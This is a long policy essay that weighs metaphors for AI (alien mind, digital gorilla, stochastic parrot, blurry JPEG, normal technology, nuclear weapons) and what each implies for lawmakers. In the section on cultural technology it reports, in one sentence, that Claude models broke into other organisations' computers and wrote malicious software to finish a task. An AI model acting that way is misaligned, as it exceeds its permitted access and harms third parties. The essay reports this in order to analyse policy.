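Models broadly resemble the humans they learned from in their language, their susceptibility to persuasion and some of their bad excuses, but they often differ in their internal methods and in where their abilities fail. Neither the similarities nor the differences help a policymaker much in predicting what goals a future system will have, which is the question that the email and the shoggoth raise most forcefully.

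### The trouble with "mind"

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues, gives reasons to doubt that calling AI alien prevents anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human. The review lists 21 concerns about the habit, including misplaced trust, emotional dependence, lost skills and confusion over who is responsible when something goes wrong. Freire and colleagues think that fluent text produces an illusion of someone behind the words, much as people see faces in clouds. They separate anthropomorphism from animism, the attribution of life or spirit to things like rivers, which need not involve anything human. Describing AI as an "alien mind" likewise attributes a mind to it without saying that the mind is human.

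Freire and colleagues find too little evidence to credit current models with human-like minds. They leave open whether an artificial system could have a very different kind of mind, but point out that it would be hard to detect because the usual behavioural comparisons might be unreliable. This is a problem for anyone who uses "alien mind" as a literal description, because an observer can learn less from a mind's conversation the stranger that mind is, and may not be able to tell whether it exists at all.

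In one study, people who credited ChatGPT with knowledge and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study does not establish cause, but if the pattern holds among officials who use these tools at work, "geniuses" is a riskier word to use in a briefing than "alien".

Mitchell objects to treating AI as an individual mind. In her view, the picture leads scientists to give models IQ tests that weren't designed for a test-taker that had read much of the internet. It also helps companies in court. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks, an argument that would fail if a model were more like a library. She also thinks that regulators who imagine a rogue agent will want aggressive measures, such as limits on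 computing power. This last claim attributes too much to the metaphor, because someone who thinks a model has no mind, and worries only about criminals using models to design weapons, can want the same limits.

Defenders of the metaphor can answer some of these criticisms. Willison (2025) quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who worked on the persuasion experiment. Mollick grants that AI has no consciousness or emotions, but finds it easiest to work with when one thinks of it as "an alien person rather than a human-built machine". Users who think of a chatbot as a machine will expect it to give the same answer every time and to fail in obvious ways, and it does neither. Mollick's advice is reasonable for users. But legislators need to know more than how to get good work out of a model, and for them the harm of calling it a "person" may outweigh the benefit of calling it "alien".

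Another reply is that the comparison need not involve consciousness. Russell says in a footnote to his testimony that the field of AI offers little insight into sentience and that the problem is competence, as it is for someone losing to a better chess program. Mitchell herself found a use for the phrase in her December 2025 NeurIPS keynote, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*. Psychologists who study babies and animals can't rely on their subjects to report what they understand, so they design control experiments that rule out simpler explanations for a correct answer. Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow these methods. This version of the comparison is probably the most defensible for policy, because it commits a government to paying for better tests without requiring anyone to decide what kind of thing an AI is.

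### The Digital Gorilla

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) want to avoid the question of minds by asking about power. They argue that policymakers are caught in an "analogy trap". The EU's AI Act, for example, treats AI partly as a product that needs safety checks, partly as infrastructure and partly as an intermediary that owes people information. Each comparison brings its own rules, but none deals with the total influence a system gains over institutions.

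Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues instead propose treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside the people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to organise their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and cannot easily bypass or override it. They insist that this describes a function and does not make AI a person. They compare it to how institutions came to treat corporations as actors without supposing that corporations have souls.

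This leads them to propose a system of checks modelled on the American constitution. Local communities could veto the use of an AI system after an impact assessment, and the system's authority to make decisions would lapse unless renewed. A central oversight body could subpoena evidence, and the law would bar AI from any role in some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum. Organisations that deploy AI would owe a duty of loyalty to the people it affects.

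Several of these are good ideas, but the gorilla is another analogy, and some of the paper's own cases fit it poorly. One is the formula the British government used to assign grades in 2020, after the pandemic had cancelled exams. It marked down pupils at disadvantaged schools, the public protested, and ministers dropped it within days. They had chosen the formula themselves and were able to override it, so it fails the test of being hard to override. The comparison with corporations is also incomplete. A company has assets to seize and directors to question, whereas Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues concede that an AI system can answer for a failure or promise reform only through the humans around it. Nearly all the duties they propose therefore fall on officials and firms, and a parliament could pass them while still regarding AI as equipment.

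### Whether AI should have legal standing

Some lawyers have proposed legal personhood for AI on practical grounds, without claiming that it has feelings. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The Commission did not take up the idea. A robot with no money cannot compensate anybody, so the scheme would have needed an insurance fund. The law can require manufacturers to pay into such a fund without making robots legal persons.

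Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection in October 2026. He warned AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. He also wanted decisions about life, liberty and the use of force to remain under human oversight. Freire and colleagues similarly worry that companies might blame "the AI" for their own choices. They cite an experiment in which describing a system as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided responsibility between it and its creators.

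The warning applies most directly to the species metaphor, and to the gorilla metaphor if readers forget that it is meant only to describe power. It applies less to the email and shoggoth metaphors, because people who want to switch something off or lock it up do not usually propose giving it rights. The warning also does not settle whether some future system could suffer. If one could, legislators might protect it without making it a legal person, as they do with laboratory animals, whose keepers remain responsible for what happens to them.

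## Does "stochastic parrot" lead policymakers to dismiss AI?

People who call AI an alien mind assume that it has a mind. The linguist Emily Bender thinks it doesn't, and she and three co-authors coined the best-known phrase for that view, "stochastic parrot." The phrase describes a system that repeats language without meaning anything by it. "Stochastic" (governed by chance) adds that the system recombines the language it was trained on instead of quoting it word for word. A legislator who accepts this description may reasonably wonder why such a system needs to be regulated, although the paper that introduced the phrase warned about the dangers of these systems.

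### What the 2021 paper argued

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system that learns to predict text from the text around it. After "the minister declined to", for example, a model gives "comment" a high probability because that word often comes next. Early models used only the last few words, usually five or fewer. Transformers, the design behind today's models, use much longer passages, so their output can stay on topic for paragraphs.

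Bender and colleagues gave two reasons for denying that this is understanding. First, a language pairs forms, such as letters and sounds, with meanings, and the models had learned from forms alone. Second, when researchers removed accidental clues from comprehension tests, they showed that the models had been relying on those clues. Bender and colleagues argued that people think otherwise because anyone who reads a fluent sentence automatically imagines somebody who meant it. Readers may then assume that this person will answer for what the sentence says. They gave the example of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

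Much of the paper concerns training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model, on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Another team discarded every page that contained any of about 400 taboo words, which also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for each other. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document.

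"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also objected to the energy used in training. Its most striking number came from earlier research, which estimated that training one Transformer, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. Later in 2021, Google researchers calculated that the search had actually emitted about 3 tonnes. The paper was more far-sighted in pointing out that running a popular model could eventually use much more energy than training it.

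"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" recommends that researchers weigh the costs before they build, imagine that a project has failed and work out why, and look for ways to watermark synthetic text. Its conclusion calls the imitation of human behaviour "a bright line in ethical AI development". None of this implies that the technology can be ignored.

The parrot metaphor leaves out the risk that a model will answer dangerous questions correctly. In one passage, Bender and colleagues considered people who ask a model for "dangerous knowledge", such as how to avoid taxes, and assumed that these users would know the answers were not credible. A regulator who relied on that passage would prepare for fluent nonsense but not for a model that gives a criminal correct instructions.

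### From warning to insult

In late 2020 most language models worked inside other products. A transcription program might use one to choose between "recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach". *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025) includes an October 2024 interview in which Bender recalls feeling "on thin ice" when the "stochastic parrot" paper discussed models that write text for people to read, because few people used them that way. That use became common after ChatGPT was released in late 2022.

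By then the phrase was spreading. Google had reportedly dismissed Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, out of alarm at it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that he was a stochastic parrot "and so r u", and the American Dialect Society made the phrase its AI-related word of the year for 2023. Bender thinks that people invested in AI turned it into a caricature, first taking it as an insult to the models and then using it against each other. She would now prefer people to think of the verb "to parrot", since real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives.

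The caricature has some basis, though, because Bender herself draws conclusions about what models cannot do. Interviewers told her that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, had told Stanford students to ask a language model to clone TikTok, take its users and music, and write the program in 30 seconds. Bender replied that Schmidt did not know how such models work and that "you can't instruct it to do that for you". She also said that when a model's output is true or useful, "that's by chance".

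The authors had to say what they wanted from governments in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, cited their paper in demanding a pause in training the most powerful models. They disowned the letter. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes their statement, which endorsed the letter's call for watermarking but rejected its talk of "powerful digital minds" as fearmongering and hype. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* urges regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. In a later interview with Gulan, a Kurdish media group, Bender wanted governments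 to protect privacy, the environment and workers' right to organise, and to protect the public from synthetic media.

The researchers who coined "stochastic parrot" dismissed one set of risks and asked for more regulation of another. Consumer law fits their approach well. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission took action against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. An official who takes AI companies' claims at face value is less likely to bring such a case.

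The same scepticism is less useful for judging warnings. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender says that when companies say "AI" they mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", and that stories of AI ending humanity are not close to current reality. Companies profit from seeming to own something powerful, but a warning can help to sell a product and still be correct, so legislators still have to check the evidence for it.

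### Autocomplete and the blurry JPEG

"Autocomplete" makes the same point as "stochastic parrot" in a more familiar word, and it can keep people from asking a chatbot questions it has no way to answer. *Assistant, Parrot, or Colonizing Loudspeaker?* (Gupta, Atef and colleagues, 2024) opens with a teacher in Texas who pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. ChatGPT wrongly said yes, and several students were unable to graduate on time. It had no access to the text it had produced for other people, so it could only give a plausible answer. The teacher probably would not have asked if he had thought of ChatGPT as autocomplete.

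"Stochastic parrot" is weaker as a guide to policy, because it describes how developers begin to train a model, not what the finished model can do. The Institute for Law & AI's list of analogies includes a similar phrase, "just better algorithms", which the institute associates with business as usual and the ordinary regulation of information technology. The word "just" is misleading because a simple process can produce complex results, as evolution produced tigers by favouring animals that leave more offspring.

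The science fiction writer Ted Chiang offered a more careful comparison in the New Yorker in February 2023, when he called ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG file saves space by discarding detail, and the computer fills the gaps with a guess when it displays the picture. To show how this can go wrong, Chiang described a Xerox photocopier that a German building firm used in 2013. The original plan gave three rooms different areas, but the copy's labels, though perfectly legible, all read 14.13 square metres, because the machine had classed the original labels as similar and stored only one. Chiang thought that chatbots' false statements might arise in a similar way.

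The JPEG comparison can support copyright claims, since a compressed copy is still a copy, and would help the artists who describe image generators as collage tools. It may also excuse developers from responsibility for bias. The Institute for Law & AI groups it with the metaphor of AI as a mirror, which can suggest that any prejudice in the output comes from society and not from the technology. That is at most partly true, because developers choose which pages to collect and which to filter out.

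Chiang also made a testable prediction. He observed that the best way to compress a million sums is to learn arithmetic, and he took GPT-3's failure to add large numbers as a sign that it had not learned the rules. By his reasoning, a model that learned such rules would be more than a blurry copy.

### AI as a cultural technology and as a normal one

Political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans argued in Science in March 2025 that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market condenses what millions of people want into a price, and a bureaucracy condenses their lives into categories on a form. Both lose detail but let people use knowledge that no individual has. In their view, a large model does the same with the text and images people have produced.

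Comparing AI to print and markets is much more respectful than calling it a "parrot", because nobody thinks that print or markets were trivial. The comparison directs legislators to questions that those earlier technologies raised, such as how to divide the gains between those who produce knowledge and those who distribute it, whether everyone's writing and thinking will become more alike, and what new norms and institutions could limit the damage, as editors and libraries did for print. Farrell and colleagues think that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from this work. But in the summer of 2026, Claude models broke into other organisations' computers and wrote malicious software to finish a task. Markets and printing presses have done great harm, but not by acting in this way, so that part of the argument is now harder to accept.

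Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* a month later. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything over several decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, which is slower, and from changing how hospitals, courts and factories operate, which is slower still. They expect safety rules and organisational habits to slow AI's adoption most where mistakes have serious consequences, which would give governments time to adapt.

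Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy advice on that timetable. They oppose non-proliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful models through licences or a ban on releasing weights, because they think such limits would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a few companies. They prefer resilience, which means accepting that some people will misuse AI and strengthening society's defences at many points. Governments could fund research into risks, protect whistleblowers, require companies to report incidents, and help defenders use AI to repair software before attackers exploit it. Most of these measures would be worth having even if Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong about the pace of change.

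"AI as Normal Technology" has been quoted loosely outside the paper. A South African article from August 2025, listed in the press coverage on Bender's *Media* page, calls AI "just normal technology" in its headline. The added "just" makes AI sound unimportant, although electricity is also a normal technology and was very important. When an adviser calls AI "normal technology", some listeners will probably add the "just" themselves.

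### Who has used these descriptions to discount a risk?

It is hard to find a clear case of policymakers dismissing AI because of the phrase "stochastic parrot". Officials and legislators have often played down extreme risks from AI, but no prominent bill seems to have failed because a legislator called AI a parrot or autocomplete.

The nearest example comes from a former politician, Nick Clegg, who had been Britain's deputy prime minister and was Meta's head of global affairs by July 2023. That month he defended his employer's decision to let others download its Llama 2 model. He told the BBC that warnings about human extinction concerned systems that did not yet exist, and that the models of the time were in many ways "quite stupid".

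David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote in August 2025 that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong because no company's model had improved itself and left the others behind. OpenAI had just released GPT-5, and the headlines on Bender's page from the following week include one about the model's "disappointing debut" and another that reads "What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?" Sacks's argument was about how fast AI was improving and did not depend on the view that models lack understanding. His own office was also promoting AI as vital to American power.

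Other politicians have put present harms ahead of speculative ones, as Emily Bender and her co-authors on the parrot paper did in 2023. In August 2024 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, opposed California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophes. She complained that it concentrated on hypothetical dangers and largely ignored proven ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. The governor vetoed it the next month, mainly arguing that a model's size is a poor measure of its danger. In Britain, the House of Lords communications committee concluded in February 2024 that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract ministers from more immediate problems, though it also wanted safety tests for high-risk models. People who call language models stochastic parrots would agree with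 much of this, but others can reach the same priorities without any view on how the models work.

Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) describes more ordinary reasons for inaction. The Senate leadership's AI road map and its supporting material mentioned existential risk only once. IBM's chief privacy officer had told the senators that she did not think AI posed such a risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime. As many as 100 IBM executives then visited Washington to discuss AI legislation. IBM used a different analogy, the Linux operating system, whose code anyone can inspect. It proposed that the courts hold developers and users liable for harm. Mitt Romney, who wanted federal oversight of frontier models, said Congress moves "as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year.

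Some senators have set the risks aside while believing that AI is enormously powerful. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that speakers almost never mentioned catastrophic risk, because they treated AI as a race with China and any restriction as a step towards European over-regulation. Mowshowitz opposes that position, and his account is hostile. Still, it suggests that persuading legislators that AI is capable won't necessarily make them take its risks seriously.

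### What the 2026 results show

Computer scientists have long studied a puzzle called 3-SAT. Given a list of yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving up to three of the choices, the task is to find out whether any set of answers meets every condition. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^n attempts for n choices, so each added choice doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better, because the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. Many results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it.

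In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow (October 2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (October 2026) published its own proof, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. The o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n.

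On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every well-behaved transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of the space within itself, just as the points on a globe's axis stay on the axis when it spins. The paper showed that some transformations do not. *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (December 2026) reports that an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample, the company's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

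These results are very hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's useful output is true by chance. Most of what computer scientists had written about the Exponential Time Hypothesis treated it as probably true, so a system that only repeated the most common opinion would have endorsed it. Bender and colleagues argued that people read coherence into a model's text, but that can't explain the success here, because a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules.

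Bender could reply that a formal proof is a manipulation of symbols, which is what she always said models do. That would preserve her claim about meaning but make it matter less in practice. The 2021 paper held that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". If research mathematics is such a task, then writing software and planning a cyberattack may be too, and a policymaker can predict very little from the limit. Developers now also train models by rewarding answers that a computer can check, so models learn from more than which words tend to follow which.

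Predictions that models would remain weak because they only predict text have failed outside mathematics too. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (404 Media, October 2026) describes mostly functional clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products that AI had written. These took longer than 30 seconds, and Bender was right that copying a program does not copy its community of users, but the software part of Schmidt's request no longer sounds ignorant. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

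Narayanan and Kapoor's view holds up better than the "stochastic parrot" metaphor, because their main claim is about how quickly institutions adopt AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen only 2.1% in a year, far short of an economic explosion. One of their narrower predictions looks weaker. They expected that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity may not count as acting against one's interests, but an adviser should no longer assume that trained people are already as persuasive as it is possible to be.

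### What survives

The paper's argument about bias applies to capable models too. A system can prove a theorem and still rank job applicants unfairly, because a proof can be checked, while a ranking depends on whose judgements the system learned from. In March 2024, Bloomberg reporters found racial bias when they tested OpenAI's GPT as a recruiting tool. Newer models need their own bias tests, even if they score higher in mathematics.

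Models also still make fluent errors. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and, as Retraction Watch reported that month, withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians can catch such mistakes, and computers can check many proofs automatically, but a benefits office that uses a model to summarise claimants' letters has no comparable automatic check.

The labour questions become more pressing as AI models become more capable. Companies still depend on people who label data and on writers whose work they took without payment. In the 2024 interview, Bender recalls a Department of Homeland Security presentation on its concern for intellectual property in AI. She says the department meant the companies' trained weights and expressly excluded the work of the people whose data the companies had collected. A parliament can correct that priority without first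 deciding whether the models understand what they read.

The point about accountability has already come up in a legal case. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a man whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

The parrot metaphor could weaken liability claims against AI companies in the United States, where Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users write. The Institute for Law & AI explains that a chatbot might share this protection if courts compare it to a search engine, but probably not if they decide that it creates new content. A company could therefore argue that its model only repeats what other people have said. This contradicts Bender's definition, in which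 a *stochastic* parrot composes sentences that nobody wrote, but a judge who remembers only the word "parrot" may miss the distinction.

Whether a model means anything by its words, or has any experience, is a separate question from what it can do. Freire and colleagues trace much of the confusion to an old habit of treating language as proof of thought. Descartes held that no machine could arrange words appropriately in every circumstance, and until recently no machine came close, so people rarely had to distinguish speaking well from having a mind. Freire and colleagues argue that claims that a model also has understanding, consciousness or other such qualities each need their own evidence. Consciousness would matter to a law on the treatment of AI systems, but a law on testing whether a model can break into a hospital's network can rely on the test result alone.

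## How far is AI like nuclear weapons?

Many people who worry about dangers such as a model breaking into a hospital's network compare AI to nuclear weapons rather than to a parrot, a metaphor of little use to officials with such worries. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement asking the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers committed to treating these dangers as similarly urgent, but they could still believe that AI works nothing like a bomb and needs quite different rules.

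### Who makes the comparison, and why

Some speakers use the comparison to convey how dangerous they think AI is. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) quote Elon Musk's opinion that AI poses a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons. Others use it to argue for a particular institution. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested a counterpart to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear power plants. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also held up the IAEA as a guide, though he did not explicitly endorse the nuclear comparison. People who want to speed up AI development also draw on nuclear history. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a crash programme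 modelled on the Manhattan Project.

In September 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker called AI "dangerous on the level of nuclear weapons" in an interview reported in ABC News' *Gov. Pritzker* (2026). He wanted Congress to regulate AI but did not support Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence. He thought a ban was unachievable because AI already exists, and said "we don't need to shut it down entirely."

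Ten days later Pritzker published an essay, *March Us Toward the Summit, Not the Chasm* (2026). It opens with President Johnson signing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers. Pritzker asks for similar talks on AI with allies and adversaries, and complains that President Trump missed an opportunity when he hosted China's president the week before. Pritzker recommends that domestic rules start from the law he signed in July, which requires AI companies to undergo annual independent audits, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and explain their systems' risks to the public.

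Pritzker's law requires private AI firms to pass an annual audit. This looks much more like the regulation of nuclear power plants, which private companies run under public supervision, than the control of atom bombs, which no government lets private firms build on such terms. CBS News (2026) reported that by November he had put AI safety into a 200-point agenda for the incoming Democratic Congress, in the same item as privacy and data centres. The law may well be sensible, but a legislator who took the comparison with the bomb literally would want something far stricter, so the comparison explains only why Pritzker thinks the law is urgent.

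In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, and that the same is true of nuclear weapons. On that view, Pritzker is right to put his audits before his treaty.

### What 43 studies took from nuclear history

Researchers have used the comparison in more detail than politicians have. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language publications, then followed up reference lists. Each work had to be mainly about AI's risks or governance and draw explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions. Hatz left out works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations,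 or only wanted to extend existing agreements to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons. This method is good for collecting lessons, but it cannot show what share of researchers find the analogy useful, because the sample excludes works that dismiss it in a paragraph.

The works cover four problem areas, the first of which is the early years of a dangerous technology. Between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first bomb test in 1945, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their research secret, with limited success. Soviet spies later infiltrated the American programme. Toby Ord, one of the reviewed authors, concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals close behind would leave them little time for it.

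A second group of authors writes about rivalry between states. Most reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, since AI has many uses besides weapons, but they still borrow from the theory of arms races. Stafford and colleagues combined that theory with the theory of patent races and found that investing in safety can increase the danger if it encourages a competitor to deploy a less mature system sooner.

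The works on international institutions discuss the IAEA most, and mostly stress its limits as a model. The remaining group covers domestic safety regulation, and Hatz finds it the most optimistic. It draws on nuclear power, along with aviation and medicines. One principle from nuclear safety would require a developer to show that a system's risks stay below a set level before going ahead, so the regulator would not have to prove the system dangerous. Nuclear liability law, another precedent, typically makes a plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what the operator can owe, and requires insurance or a government guarantee.

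Critics of the analogy usually point to the differences between the two technologies. Hatz replies that researchers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require the two to be closely alike. Concepts such as deterrence help them describe a rivalry precisely, even one that works differently from the nuclear rivalry. They also draw warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and a plan that locked in one country's lead in AI could fail for the same reason. The Baruch Plan also widens the range of options by showing that great powers once seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon, which makes a proposal for international control of AI harder to dismiss as naive.

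This is a good answer to people who reject the comparison because the technologies differ, but drawing warnings from nuclear history requires more similarity than Hatz suggests. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's rivals are suspicious of each other for similar reasons. A policy that failed for nuclear weapons might still work for AI because the technology is different. The wider range of options that nuclear history offers is not always a benefit, since it makes secrecy and pre-emptive attack easier to propose, as well as international control. A witness before a committee may also have only two minutes to explain differences that a researcher can set out in a full article.

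### Where the two match

Policies that copy a nuclear institution directly do need a likeness, though seldom in every respect. The table compares the features that matter most.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Policy that depends on the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Large numbers of advanced chips | Controlling the supply of an essential input |
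| Detectability | Radioactive material, large specialised plants | Large data centres, but software and chips that emit no radiation | Treaties that rivals can verify |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs new material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Stopping the finished product from spreading |
| Ownership | Governments | Mostly private companies | Agreements that bind only governments |
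| Breadth of use | Few uses, with technical lines between power and bombs | Very many uses, with no such line | Sharing peaceful uses while banning dangerous ones |
| Speed of change | Fast at first, then slower | Fast, with falling costs | Fixed technical limits and slowly negotiated treaties |
| Shared catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Nothing comparable so far | Strong controls that need wide public consent |

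The match is closest in the first row. A country cannot make a bomb without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, and a company cannot train a frontier model without large numbers of advanced chips. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's compute. Those two governments could therefore do a lot to restrict the training of new models. Several authors in Hatz's review want to apply the logic of uranium controls to chips, though they acknowledge that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect.

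It is even harder for a government to find out what a rival's AI can do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI can't be counted as easily as planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same data centre and disagree about who is ahead, and each might then enter a crisis expecting to win.

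The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on copying. A spy who steals a bomb design still has to find plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than its developer needed to train it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them, and users can remove the model's protections with a little more training. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls on software and data have historically worked much less well than controls on physical goods. Controlling chips can therefore slow the arrival of new models but gives a government little power over copies of existing ones.

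Private ownership complicates agreements between states. According to Klyman and Piliero, in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two. A treaty on AI would need national laws that bind those companies. States have faced this difficulty before. The Outer Space Treaty, for example, holds them responsible for what their companies do in space.

Breadth of use is a harder problem. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which typically receive reactor fuel and promise not to enrich uranium themselves. This works because a country can generate electricity without the processes needed only for a bomb. No similar promise is possible for a model that helps chemists find new drugs, because the same knowledge could help someone make a nerve agent.

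Klyman and Piliero count rapid change as a similarity between the two technologies, while most of Hatz's authors count AI's speed as a difference. Each view is right about a different period. Seven years after Hiroshima, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb several hundred times as powerful as the one it had dropped there. But bomb-makers still need uranium or plutonium, so controls on those materials remain relevant. A limit on AI set as a number of arithmetic operations can become outdated within a few years. Rules about conduct may last longer. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement, the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres and to give notice of some of them, and these rules applied whatever ships they had. Klyman and Piliero suggest that governments could similarly notify each other of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

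Nuclear history supports the last row, the one people cite most confidently, less than they think. Many authors argue that governments agreed to control nuclear weapons because they had seen Hiroshima, and that AI has had no such event. Yet the Baruch Plan failed within a few years, and the NPT came 23 years after the bombing. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz reviews, think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. Pritzker's essay credits the Cuban missile crisis, in which no nuclear weapon was detonated. If either account is right, governments may agree on limits for AI without a catastrophe, and might not agree even after one.

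Some ideas borrowed from nuclear policy depend on hardly any of these similarities. A permissive action link is a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without the right code. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Jason Matheny, a former White House official, wants governments to find "the permissive action link for AI", a safety technology that a country would be glad to see its rivals use. This doesn't depend on AI having an equivalent of uranium or Hiroshima, but it does require trust. Jeffrey Ding, another of Hatz's co-authors, found that when safety technology is complex, a country can't share it without close technical co-operation, which may expose its own secrets.

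### Sole authority and public release

*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) starts its nuclear comparison with the person who decides to use the weapon, while most others start with the weapon itself. An American president can order a nuclear launch from anywhere on Earth without anyone else's consent. Gibbons argues that the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, also act alone when they decide to release a model, and that such decisions could eventually harm millions of people.

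Gibbons distinguishes a nuclear launch, which could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, from the release of an AI model, which does its harm later, through people who use it to attack power grids, for example, or to develop biological weapons. Gibbons quotes two experts who argued in Foreign Affairs in 2026 that the nuclear world has "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. Governments keep their warheads even when they threaten to use them, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their products.

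On this view, the problem is that one person has too much power, and the usual proposals for inspecting chips would not solve it. American legislators have introduced bills to limit a president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, and some nuclear-armed countries already require more than one person to agree to their use. An equivalent rule for AI could require a company to get the consent of an independent board or a regulator before releasing a model above a certain level of danger. Such a rule would not depend on how AI works, and a legislator could support it without believing that AI will cause extinction.

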